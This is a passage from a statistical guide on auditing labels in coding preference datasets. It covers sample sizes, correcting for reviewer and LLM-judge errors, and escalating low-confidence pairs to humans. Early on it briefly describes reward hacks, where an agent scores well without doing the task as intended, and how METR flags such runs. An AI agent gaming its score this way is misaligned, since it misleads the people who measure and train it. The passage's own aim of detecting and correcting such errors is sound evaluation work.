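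The 27 hours is a rough guide. METR mostly times skilled people who are new to the task, and someone who knows the project would be faster. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A figure 2.3 times lower would still be about 12 hours.

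Reviewing a pair for an hour takes less than 4% of the time needed to do a 27-hour task. If every issue in the running example took 27 hours, doing all 1,000 once by hand would take 27,000 hours, almost three times the 10,000 hours needed to review all 10,000 pairs at an hour each.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag long runs that may contain reward hacks, where an agent gets a good score without doing the task as intended. Several people then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. This takes far less time than repeating the tasks, but the checks can miss some hacks.

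A preference pair allows another shortcut, because the reviewer only has to find a difference that matters. A program can run both patches on thousands of inputs and keep the inputs on which they behave differently. The reviewer then reads the issue and decides which behaviour matches it, without needing to understand every line of either patch. This method won't reveal a bug that both patches share, but such a bug normally doesn't change which patch the reviewer should prefer.

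The method works well for functions with clear inputs and outputs. It's harder to use when a patch changes a user interface, a database or the structure of a large codebase. Finding no difference doesn't prove the patches are equally correct, because the program may not have tried the right inputs. The method also can't show whether a design will make the next year of work on the project harder. For such tasks, a team could have a maintainer review a few pairs at length instead of many people skimming them.

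### Checking the reviewers with planted pairs

Once the review is running, the team can test its reviewers the same way it tested the model judge, by adding pairs with known answers to the queue. These pairs should include unrequested changes as well as inserted bugs and harmless edits, and they need to look like the other pairs. Tufano and colleagues, for example, avoided bugs that would make a program crash because developers would have spotted them too easily.

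Suppose the team plants 50 such pairs among 1,000 and the reviewers get 10 of them wrong. Their estimated error rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 33%. That is enough to show that a single verdict shouldn't overturn a label, but not enough to rank five reviewers who judged 10 planted pairs each.

Real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the true error rate could be higher. The team can make the test more realistic by reusing pairs that reviewers disagreed about and that a senior developer later settled with clear evidence. It should give these pairs only to reviewers who haven't seen them.

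The team can also use planted pairs to test whether model assistance helps its own reviewers. It can give half of them a critique after their first verdict, ask the other half to look again without one, and compare how many verdicts in each group change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Without the second group, the team might credit the critique with improvements that come from spending more time on the pair.

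## How many pairs to review to know the error rate

If reviewers made no mistakes, the team could estimate the share of wrong labels among its 10,000 to within 3 percentage points by reviewing about 450 randomly chosen pairs, each from a different issue. Reviewers do make mistakes, so the real margin of error is wider. A model judge can narrow it a little, but usually by less than the judge's accuracy suggests.

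### The size of a random sample

The team draws the audit sample at random, so every pair has the same chance of review. Pairs chosen for review because they look suspicious don't belong in this sample.

If reviewers find a share $\hat e$ of $n$ labels wrong, the 95% margin of error $m$ is roughly $1.96\sqrt{\hat e(1-\hat e)/n}$. Solving for $n$ gives the sample size:

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,\hat e(1-\hat e)}{m^2},\qquad\text{for example}\quad\frac{3.84\times0.12\times0.88}{0.03^2}\approx450$$

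Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. The table assumes that 12% of labels are wrong and rounds to the nearest 10.

| Margin | Pairs, to predict errors in future batches | Pairs, for these 10,000 labels only |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 160 | 160 |
| ±3 points | 450 | 430 |
| ±2 points | 1,010 | 920 |
| ±1 point | 4,060 | 2,890 |

The numbers in the last column are smaller because the team no longer has to guess about the pairs it has read. If the team leaves ties out of the count, it should draw extra pairs to replace them.

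Whether 450 pairs are enough depends on how close the true error rate is to the 10% target. If the team finds 54 wrong labels, the estimate is 12% with an interval of 9.3% to 15.3%, so the dataset might still meet the target. With 32 or fewer wrong labels, the whole interval is below 10%, and with 58 or more, the whole interval is above it. The 2% limit on labels that wrongly favour the longer patch is harder to check, because the team can confirm it only if they find at most 3 such labels among the 450.

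These intervals use Wilson's formula, where $z=1.96$:

$$\frac{n\hat e+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat e(1-\hat e)+\frac{z^2}{4}}$$

It works roughly like adding two wrong and two right labels to the sample. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) compared several methods in simulations and found the simpler textbook interval among the least accurate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against using the textbook interval with fewer than a few hundred items.

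The textbook formula wrongly gives a margin of error of zero when reviewers find no errors. The team can instead calculate an upper bound from the chance of finding no errors in $n$ pairs, which is $(1-e)^n$ at an error rate of $e$. This chance falls to 5% when $e$ is about $3/n$, so if reviewers find no errors in 300 pairs, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 299 trials as the exact minimum for ruling out a 1% rate. Distinguishing between two low rates takes more data. Kaur calculates that a clean sample must contain 458 trials before it is ten times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%.

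### One pair from each issue

Wrong labels cluster by issue, so judging all 10 pairs from one issue gives a less precise estimate of the error rate than judging 10 pairs from different issues, though it takes less time because the reviewer reads only one issue and learns one project. For example, *UTBoost* (2025), which generates extra tests for SWE-bench, found inadequate tests for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, 92 were wrong.

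The *design effect* measures how much information this clustering costs. If reviewers read $k$ pairs per issue and the correlation between labels within an issue is $\rho$, it is

$$D=1+(k-1)\rho$$

The correlation is 0 when one wrong label makes the issue's other labels no more likely to be wrong, and 1 when an issue's labels are all right or all wrong. With 10 pairs per issue and a correlation of 0.2 (an illustrative value), $D$ is 2.8. The 450 pairs then provide as much information as about 160 independent ones, and the margin grows from 3 points to 5.

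Measured correlations can be larger. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 model answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones.

The team can fix this by drawing 450 issues at random and then one pair from each. Every issue in the running example has 10 pairs, so every pair still has the same chance of selection. If some issues had more pairs than others, the team would need to give more weight to the pairs drawn from those issues.

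A second pair from the same issue can be worth reading if it takes little enough extra time. Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes to understand an issue and 40 minutes to judge each pair. Reading one pair per issue takes 60 minutes for each independent pair's worth of information. Reading two takes the same time for that much information and also lets the team estimate the correlation between pairs from the same issue, but reading all 10 takes about 118 minutes for it.

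### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Suppose the review catches 85% of wrong labels and wrongly overturns 5% of right ones. These illustrative rates apply to the running example from here on. If 12% of labels are wrong, reviewers overturn

$$0.85\times0.12+0.05\times0.88=0.146$$

or 14.6% of them. In a sample of 450, that is about 66 labels, of which 20 were right. Reviewers also miss about 8 wrong labels.

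To undo the distortion, call the catch rate $c$, the false overturn rate $f$, the true error rate $e$ and the share overturned $r$. Then

$$r=ce+f(1-e)=f+(c-f)e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e=\frac{r-f}{c-f}$$

Here the correction gives $(0.146-0.05)/0.80$, which is 12% again.

The team can estimate $c$ and $f$ from planted pairs, whose winners are already known. The evaluator labels these pairs like any others, and reviewers check its labels. The share of wrong labels that reviewers overturn estimates $c$, and the share of correct labels they overturn estimates $f$.

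The team needs planted pairs that actually mislead the evaluator, because putting wrong labels on easy pairs would make the catch rate look too high.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, apply this correction to human graders and work out how much uncertainty it adds. With $n$ audited pairs, $m_w$ planted pairs with wrong labels and $m_r$ with right ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

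$$\frac{1}{(c-f)^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+\frac{e^2c(1-c)}{m_w}+\frac{(1-e)^2f(1-f)}{m_r}\right]$$

The next table shows the resulting margins for 450 audited pairs.

| Planted pairs with right labels | Planted pairs with wrong labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | ±7.9 points |
| 80 | 20 | ±7.1 points |
| 400 | 100 | ±4.8 points |
| No limit | No limit | ±4.1 points |

Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the false overturn rate. This rate applies to the 88% of labels that are right, so even a small error in it affects many labels.

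The team can do less work by having a senior developer recheck the 66 overturned labels. If that removes every false overturn and nothing else, $f$ is zero and the team only has to divide by the catch rate. With 50 wrongly labelled planted pairs, the margin is then ±3.6 points, and the whole audit takes about 566 reviews.

The corrected rate can still be too low if planted mistakes are easier to catch than real ones. If 12% of the labels are wrong, and reviewers catch 85% of the planted mistakes but only 70% of the real ones, they overturn 12.8% of labels and the corrected rate is 9.8%. The dataset would then seem to meet the 10% target when it doesn't. A larger sample would not fix this and would make the team more confident in the wrong rate.

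False overturns also make the 300-pair rule hard to use. Reviewers who wrongly overturn 5% of correct labels would report about 15 errors in 300 correctly labeled pairs.

### Error rates for different kinds of pairs

An average error rate can hide a higher rate in one part of the dataset. Suppose 8% of the 6,000 pass-fail labels and 18% of the 4,000 same-outcome labels are wrong (illustrative rates again). The average is 12%, but the pass-fail pairs already meet the 10% target, while the same-outcome pairs miss it by 8 percentage points.

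To measure both, the team divides the dataset into these two groups, or *strata*, and draws 225 pairs from each. The overall rate is 0.6 times the pass-fail rate plus 0.4 times the same-outcome rate. Ignoring reviewer error, the margins of error are 3.5 percentage points for pass-fail pairs, 5.0 for same-outcome pairs and 2.9 for the whole dataset.

Errors can also be concentrated in one language or repository. If a script misreads test results in one language, 40% of that language's 500 labels might be wrong. That would account for 200 of the 1,200 wrong labels, but a random sample of 450 pairs would include only about 22 from that language. *UTBoost* found that the Django and SymPy repositories had the most tasks with inadequate tests and the most wrong patches.

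Measuring 10 strata to within 3 points each could take 4,500 reviews. A more realistic plan is to review at least 50 pairs in every stratum the team worries about. If 6 of the 50 labels are wrong, the confidence interval for the error rate is about 6% to 24%, which is wide but rules out 40%.

When pairs are divided into strata of very different sizes, reviewing more pairs from the larger strata gives a better estimate of the overall error rate than reviewing the same number from each. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to about 8,000 exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 reviewed answers, the typical error in estimating the model's accuracy was 4.56 points when every group got the same number of reviews, and 2.46 points when larger groups got more.

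The model's stated confidence was often wrong, but that didn't bias the result, because grouping answers by confidence only determined which ones to sample. A team could group pairs by the evaluator's confidence in the same way.

### Combining human labels with a model judge

A model judge can check all 10,000 labels cheaply. Suppose the team uses a judge that had no part in proposing the labels, and it flags 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, or 1,720 in all (illustrative figures). Reporting 17.2% as the error rate would be wrong, but the flags can improve an estimate based on human review.

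*Prediction-powered inference* does this by comparing how often the judge flags labels in the reviewed sample with how often it flags them in the whole dataset:

$$\hat e=\hat e_{\text{human}}+\lambda\,(j_{\text{all}}-j_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $j$ is the share of labels the judge flags, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the judge. Suppose reviewers make no mistakes and find 12% of the sample's labels wrong, while the judge flags 20% of the same labels. The judge flags 17.2% of the whole dataset, so the sample probably has a higher error rate than the dataset. With $\lambda=0.44$, the estimated error rate falls from 12% to 10.8%.

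This weight gives the smallest margin for this judge, about 2.6 points, compared with 3.0 without the judge. In the method's original form, $\lambda$ is 1, and the margin would be 3.2 points.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth. With $n$ reviewed pairs out of $N$, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the reviewers', it is

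$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)}$$

The squared correlation $\rho^2$ between this judge and the human labels is about 0.27, so 450 reviewed pairs give about as precise an estimate as 600 would without the judge. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, at which the human labels are as informative as about one and a half times as many without the judge. Below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using.

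Arawjo also presents evalstats, a software package that applies such corrections, and advises researchers to:

- collect at least 30 human labels for each condition they compare (the package gives no corrected results below 15);
- choose the items for human labelling at random;
- tune the judge on separate data, because even small prompt changes made after looking at the audit sample make the judge seem better than it is;
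- apply the correction however well the judge agrees with people.

A judge can agree with people on most items and still favour one side of a comparison. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 with human raters, which is usually considered almost perfect agreement. When there was no real difference, tests on the judge's uncorrected yes-or-no verdicts still found one about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

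In another constructed example, a judge favored longer answers, and its scores showed no benefit from a plain-writing prompt. After correction with 15 human labels per version, the plain version scored 1.43 points higher on a 25-point scale.

The minimum of 30 pairs is meant to ensure that the statistical methods work properly, but it is far too small to measure the error rate well. Without a judge, 4 wrong labels out of 30 give an interval of about 5% to 30% for the error rate.

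### Correcting the judge's own error rate

The correction for reviewers' mistakes also works for a judge. For the judge above, it gives $(0.172-0.10)/(0.70-0.10)$, or 12%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) recommends this method for reporting a model's accuracy. It describes a judge by its *sensitivity*, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *specificity*, the share of incorrect answers it rejects.

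A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% would report an accuracy of 60% for a model that is right half the time. When the true accuracy is above 75%, the same judge underestimates it.

Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in the judge's two rates as well as in its verdicts. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human-labelled ones, the interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

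The corrected intervals can be wide. They spanned 18 to 27 points on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two model answers.

Using a judge this way can give a less precise estimate than ignoring it. In the running example, the margin of error would be about 5 points, compared with 3 for the same 450 human labels alone. By the formula of Lee and colleagues, at a 12% error rate, a judge would have to classify about 92% of both wrong and right labels correctly before it improved the estimate.

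None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough to improve on human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. Choi and colleagues paired eight models as judges and test-takers on exam questions, and only 6 of the 56 pairings would have reduced the number of human labels needed. 84% of Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers were correct, but using it as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as a direct audit.

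One advantage of this method over prediction-powered inference is that it can reuse human labels from an earlier batch with a different error rate. If 25% of the labels in the earlier batch were wrong, the judge would also have flagged 25% of that batch, because it would have missed as many wrong labels as it flagged correct ones.

Prediction-powered inference with $\lambda=1$ would then make no correction and give 17.2% for the new batch. The formula based on the judge's error rates would still give 12%. But it only works if those rates stay the same, and Li's experiments with successive versions of a coding agent suggest that they often don't.

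*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to a pass-or-fail decision, such as whether fewer than 10% of labels are wrong. Suppose 7% of labels are wrong, so the judge flags 14.2% of the dataset. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, the test would pass the dataset whenever the judge flagged less than about 15.4%. If the team must estimate those rates from 450 human labels, the threshold drops to about 13.4%, and the dataset fails.

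### Why a judge can't save more than half the human labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, unbiased methods that add its verdicts to human labels can at most double the effective number of human labels. This limit holds however many verdicts the judge gives. The proof covers yes-or-no scores and human labels from a random sample of independent items, and it assumes that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time.

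In the audit, the evaluator's labels take the place of the model's answers, and they are right 88% of the time. The second judge is right about 87.6% of them, so the limit applies. (A judge that called every label right would score 88% and be useless.)

The limit comes from comparing the number of mistakes the judge makes with the number of wrong labels. Both counts include the wrong labels it misses. The rest of its mistakes are false alarms, and the rest of the wrong labels are the ones it catches. So if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong labels, it must raise at least as many false alarms as it catches wrong labels. In the running example, it catches 840 wrong labels and raises 880 false alarms.

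With so many false alarms, the squared correlation $\rho^2$ between the judge's verdicts and the truth can't exceed one half. Dorner and colleagues show that using the judge can make human labels worth at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times their number, which here is at most 2. At an error rate of 12%, the same reasoning gives a limit of 1.76, so the team would need at least 256 human reviews to match the precision of 450 without the judge.

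Savings were often smaller in their experiments. On a large set of multiple-choice questions, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one. When GPT-4 compared chat answers, the factor sometimes came close to 2 but never reached it.

The limit is less strict when the judge is better than the evaluator. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, the human labels could be as useful as up to four times as many labels. This might happen if the evaluator only ran the original tests and the judge could write and run new ones.

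The proof also doesn't cover methods that accept some bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range estimated from the human labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when separate rates were estimated for different levels of judge confidence.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects items for people to label by looking for a subset on which several models agree with one another about as much as they do on the full dataset. This reduced the human labels needed by 32.5%, but the goal was to estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with people's. A team that must show that fewer than 10% of its labels are wrong is probably better off reviewing a random sample, because the sample's margin of error doesn't depend on how the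 judge behaves.

The limit applies only to estimating the error rate. The same judge is much more useful for finding wrong labels to correct, since 49% of the labels it flags are wrong, compared with 12% of labels in the whole dataset.

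## Which pairs to send to a human

Suppose the team reviews 1,000 of its 10,000 pairs, drawn at random, and changes every label its reviewers overturn. About 120 of those labels are wrong. Reviewers correct 102 of them but also overturn 44 of the 880 right ones, so the error rate of the dataset falls only from 12% to 11.4%. If the team could instead find 2,000 pairs that contain 60% of the wrong labels, reviewing them would lower the rate to 6.5%. (All figures for the running example are illustrative, here and below.)

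Write $q$ for the share of pairs that reviewers read and $h$ for the share of all wrong labels among those pairs. With error rate $e$, catch rate $c$ and false overturn rate $f$ as before, the error rate after review is

$$e_{\text{after}}=e-c\,h\,e+f\,(q-h\,e)$$

The second term is the share of labels that reviewers correct, and the third is the share they change from right to wrong. For the 2,000 pairs, the share of labels still wrong after review is $0.12-0.85\times0.6\times0.12+0.05\times(0.2-0.072)$, or 6.5%.

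Review can also spoil more labels than it corrects. It improves a group of labels only if more than $f/(c+f)$ of them are wrong, which is 5.6% here. The labels are wrong for 36% of the 2,000 suspicious pairs but only 6% of the other 8,000, so reviewing all of those 8,000 would correct 408 labels and spoil 376. Having a senior developer recheck the overturned labels prevents most of these new errors.

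### What a judge's confidence reveals

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested escalating pairs when a judge had low confidence in its verdict. JEV is a commercial judge that returns a probability for each verdict and no written reasoning. They showed it each pair in both orders, averaged the probabilities, and escalated the pair to a stronger judge, GPT-6 Astra, if the average for JEV's preferred answer was below 90%. On 1,610 pairs not used to choose this threshold, the rule escalated 31.5%, which included 85% of JEV's errors.

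In that test, the rule worked much better on RewardBench than on JudgeBench. On RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, it caught 82% of errors by escalating 25% of pairs. On JudgeBench, a harder set that includes maths and coding, it had to escalate 65% of pairs to catch 90% of errors. An escalated JudgeBench pair was only 1.4 times as likely to be wrong as a random one, while the running example assumes a factor of 3. At 1.4, reviewing 2,000 pairs would only lower the team's error rate to 10.0%. Reviewing the 2,000 pairs with the lowest confidence would probably lower it somewhat further, but difficult coding pairs are likely to resemble JudgeBench more than RewardBench.

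The remaining errors are those the judge makes confidently. The table shows how common they are when a judge evaluates each pair once.

| Judge | RewardBench accuracy | Errors made with at least 90% confidence | JudgeBench accuracy | Errors made with at least 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 92.5% | 21% | 78.6% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 41% | 93.1% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 53% | 87.4% | 68% |

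Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the three on RewardBench, but a 90% threshold would miss more than half of its errors there. Elaborate writing makes the problem worse. JEV's confident verdicts were wrong 7.9% of the time when the worse answer was more elaborate, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. Extra checks and thorough comments in the worse patch could mislead a judge in the same way.

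Older judges' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their verdicts were right. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on chat answers. The chance that a right verdict came with higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. Using the probability the model assigned to its verdict instead raised this to 0.64. GPT-6's stated probabilities reached 0.83 to 0.91 in the tests by Li and colleagues, so newer judges can do much better, at least on short texts.

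### Other reasons to escalate

A verdict that changes under a position swap is a clear reason for a human to review the pair, but good judges rarely change their verdicts. GPT-6 changed its verdict on only 23 of the 1,850 pairs that Li and colleagues swapped, but it got about 136 of them wrong, so more than 80% of its errors were on pairs where it gave the same answer twice. Swaps are more useful with a judge like Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it was at least 90% confident in about half of the verdicts it changed.

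Choosing pairs by how much the judges disagree misses the errors they share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the same design effect that applies to pairs from one issue, the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1+8\times0.39)$, or about 2.2, independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. People also disagreed on many of these items, so some of the errors may be matters of opinion. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on RewardBench pairs.

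A much stronger second judge can still help. GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 JudgeBench pairs that JEV got wrong. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that when judges applied written grading criteria, language models repeated nearly all of JEV's confident errors. A second judge is probably more useful for checking correctness than scope or maintainability, where judges may misread the standard in the same way.

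For pass-fail pairs, the team can also escalate when a judge prefers the attempt that failed the tests. This finds some false passes and false failures, but not bugs that both the tests and the judge miss. The number of false alarms depends heavily on the judge. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study in which twelve current models reviewed hardware code. They rejected between 2% and 59% of correct modules, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. On Django patches, by contrast, Opus rejected few correct patches and accepted many wrong ones. More elaborate prompts can also make models criticise correct code more, according to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026). This method doesn't work for same-outcome pairs, which have the higher error rate in the running example, because the tests don't favour either attempt.

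Patch size and risk mainly affect how much a wrong label matters. A wrong label on a change to login code may do more harm than one on a help message, but it isn't necessarily more likely. Selecting pairs by size would also miss a one-line patch with the wrong condition. A size rule is better suited to the team's separate 2% limit, for which reviewers could read the pairs where both attempts passed and the judge chose a much longer patch.

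The team can use the random audit to check which of these signals predict wrong labels in its own data. For each signal, it compares the share of wrong labels among audited pairs that have the signal with the share among those that don't. An audit of 450 pairs contains only about 54 wrong labels, which is enough for a simple ranking based on two or three signals but not for a complicated model.

### Trust or Escalate: a limit on disagreement with people

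Li and colleagues set their 90% threshold on a small labelled sample, as the loosest one that cost at most two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone. That doesn't guarantee the same result on new pairs. Jung and colleagues choose the threshold so that, among the pairs a judge decides, it disagrees with people no more often than a stated limit $\alpha$:

1. **Measure confidence.** The judge answers the same question five times. Each time, the prompt contains five examples of one person's past choices, so the judge imitates five different annotators. The average probability of the winning answer is the confidence.
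2. **Collect human labels.** People label about 500 pairs of the same kind as the ones the judge will decide.
3. **Test a strict threshold.** Among labelled pairs above it, the method counts disagreements and calculates a 90% upper bound on the true disagreement rate. With 200 such pairs and a limit of 10%, it allows at most 14 disagreements.
4. **Lower the threshold step by step.** The method stops when the upper bound exceeds the limit and keeps the last threshold that passed.
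5. **Pass on the rest.** A stronger judge gets the pairs below the threshold, with its own threshold set in the same way. People can decide whatever the last judge leaves.

The order of the tests matters because the method can only end up with a threshold that is too loose if it first passes the strictest such threshold, and the chance of that is at most 10%. With three judges, that 10% is split equally among them, so the guarantee covers the whole chain. In at least 90% of runs of the procedure, the true disagreement rate on the accepted pairs is within the limit.

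Jung and colleagues tested a chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo on 1,000 random splits of each dataset.

| Data | Target agreement | Pairs the judges decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, summaries of Reddit posts | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| ChatArena, chat answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J, chat answers with ties | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people on only 77.8% of ChatArena pairs and 63.2% of Auto-J pairs. When its threshold was based on the observed disagreement rate instead of an upper bound on that rate, it met the target agreement rate in only about half of the runs.

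Starting with cheap judges matters less for coding pairs. At the 12 cents per review that Opus cost on Django, judging all 10,000 pairs in both orders would cost $2,400, as much as about 30 hours of a developer's time at an illustrative $80 an hour. A team can use its best judge throughout and concentrate on the last step, which determines how much people have to read.

Those pairs are also harder for people. On ChatArena, an average of 82% of annotators chose the majority answer on pairs the judges declined, and 90% did on pairs the judges decided. Reviewers may therefore make more mistakes on escalated pairs than on planted ones. If they caught 70% of wrong labels and overturned 10% of right ones, reviewing the 2,000 suspicious pairs would lower the error rate to 8.2% instead of 6.5%.

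### SCOPE: a limit on average

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a simpler measure of confidence and a less strict guarantee. The judge sees the pair in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities it gives to attempt A. If A gets 90% in one order and 60% in the other, the average $\bar p$ is 75%. The uncertainty score is the entropy of that average:

$$s=-\big[\bar p\ln\bar p+(1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\big]$$

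The entropy is 0.56 in this example. It would be 0.33 if the judge gave A 90% in both calls, and it peaks at 0.69 when the judge is evenly split. This method takes two calls instead of five, but the team needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

Each accepted pair in the labelled set adds $-\alpha$ to a running total if the judge was right and $1-\alpha$ if it was wrong. The method chooses the loosest threshold at which the total is $-1$ or less. With a 10% limit ($\alpha = 0.1$) and 200 accepted pairs, it allows 19 errors, compared with 14 under *Trust or Escalate*. The cutoff is $-1$ rather than 0 to allow for the next pair, which can add at most 0.9.

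This *conformal* guarantee assumes that the labelled pairs and the new ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. The error rate among accepted pairs is then at most 10% on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, but any single repetition can exceed that limit. With a specialised judge on MT-Bench, a set of chat answers, the error rate averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* is more useful to a team that sets its threshold once and trains on the result, because it limits how often a single run fails.

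In return, SCOPE can accept more pairs. At a 10% limit, Llama-3.1-70B decided 54% of pairs on MT-Bench, 58% on Chatbot Arena and 94% on RewardBench. With the same judge, *Trust or Escalate* decided only 17% on MT-Bench, partly because Badshah and colleagues had given it a confidence measure with only three possible values.

The results on JudgeBench are more worrying for coding. Two smaller judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, were right on about 60% of its pairs, and SCOPE let them decide only 2% and 11% of the pairs, respectively. Even with a guarantee, judges this weak would leave the team to review nearly everything. Neither method has a published test on pairs of long agent runs.

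With about 200 labelled pairs, SCOPE accepted nearly as many pairs as it did with 1,000, so the team could use its audit sample to set the threshold. Random mistakes in the labels make the method more cautious. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, the share of MT-Bench pairs that Qwen2.5-14B decided fell from 51% to 14%. But mistakes that reviewers share with the judge count as agreement, which makes the threshold too loose.

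### When the agent or the tasks change

Both guarantees hold only while new pairs resemble the labelled ones. When Badshah and colleagues set a threshold on RewardBench, which is relatively easy, and used it on Chatbot Arena, Qwen2.5-32B was wrong on 20% of the pairs it decided, twice the limit. With thresholds set on Chatbot Arena and used on RewardBench, error rates stayed well below the limit, but people would have had to label pairs that the judge could have decided.

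Jung and colleagues got a better result when only the models that wrote the answers changed. They set thresholds using some models' answers and tested them on answers from other models. They still met the target in more than 90% of runs, though the judges decided fewer pairs. But they had split the models at random, so the new ones weren't consistently stronger. Training does make agents stronger, and *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that judges accepted more failed patches from more capable agents. A team should therefore set the threshold again for each new version of its agent, and whenever it adds a programming language or a kind of task.

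Each type of pair also needs its own threshold. If two thirds of the accepted pairs are pass-fail, a 10% limit on errors across all accepted pairs still allows 5% errors on pass-fail pairs and 20% on same-outcome pairs. Li and colleagues saw a similar problem when they chose one threshold from 96 mixed pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the combination did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on RewardBench but 4.8 points worse on JudgeBench.

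### Buying human labels for training

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), short for Reinforcement Learning from Targeted Human Feedback, uses a reward model to choose which pairs people label. It first has GPT-4o label a whole dataset and trains a reward model on those labels. It then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports each label. It automatically flips the labels the model contradicts most strongly and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the labels the previous model supported, and then the cycle repeats.

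Xu and colleagues tried this on 161,000 comparisons of chat answers and 93,000 comparisons of summaries. With human labels for 6% of the chat data, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. With human labels for 7% of the summary data, it reached 88.0%, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4o. They also used the final reward models to relabel both datasets and trained a small model on them with DPO. The next table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the small model's answers after this training to its answers before.

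| Source of labels | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The "human" labels in these experiments came from the existing datasets, though, not from new labelling. Xu and colleagues first cleaned them by training a reward model on all the original human labels and flipping every label that contradicted its prediction, which was 25% of the chat labels and 20% of the summary labels. They treated the resulting labels as the correct answers throughout.

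They used the flipped labels because the originals contain many mistakes and DPO did better after the flipping. But this means every "human" answer already drew on the full set of human labels, and a reward model had helped decide what counted as correct, which probably favours a method built around a reward model. The 6% to 7% figure shows that the selection works under favourable conditions, but it isn't a sound basis for budgeting for real reviewers.

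Choosing the right pairs was also not enough by itself. In a version that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds of human labels brought accuracy on chat to 87.7% when the human labels were repeated in the data and doubtful automatic labels were left out. Without those two steps, the same number of human labels brought it only to 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels. A few corrections can have little effect when other wrong labels stay in the data.

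*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) similarly chooses pairs that resemble its reward model's known mistakes or low-confidence cases. Both approaches can miss a consistent bias. If a judge nearly always prefers the longer patch, a reward model trained on its labels will learn to prefer longer patches too, and will support the judge's wrong labels. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking people about a sample, under 0.1% of the data, from the pairs where the reward model most strongly supports the label.

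### Auditing the pairs that nobody escalated

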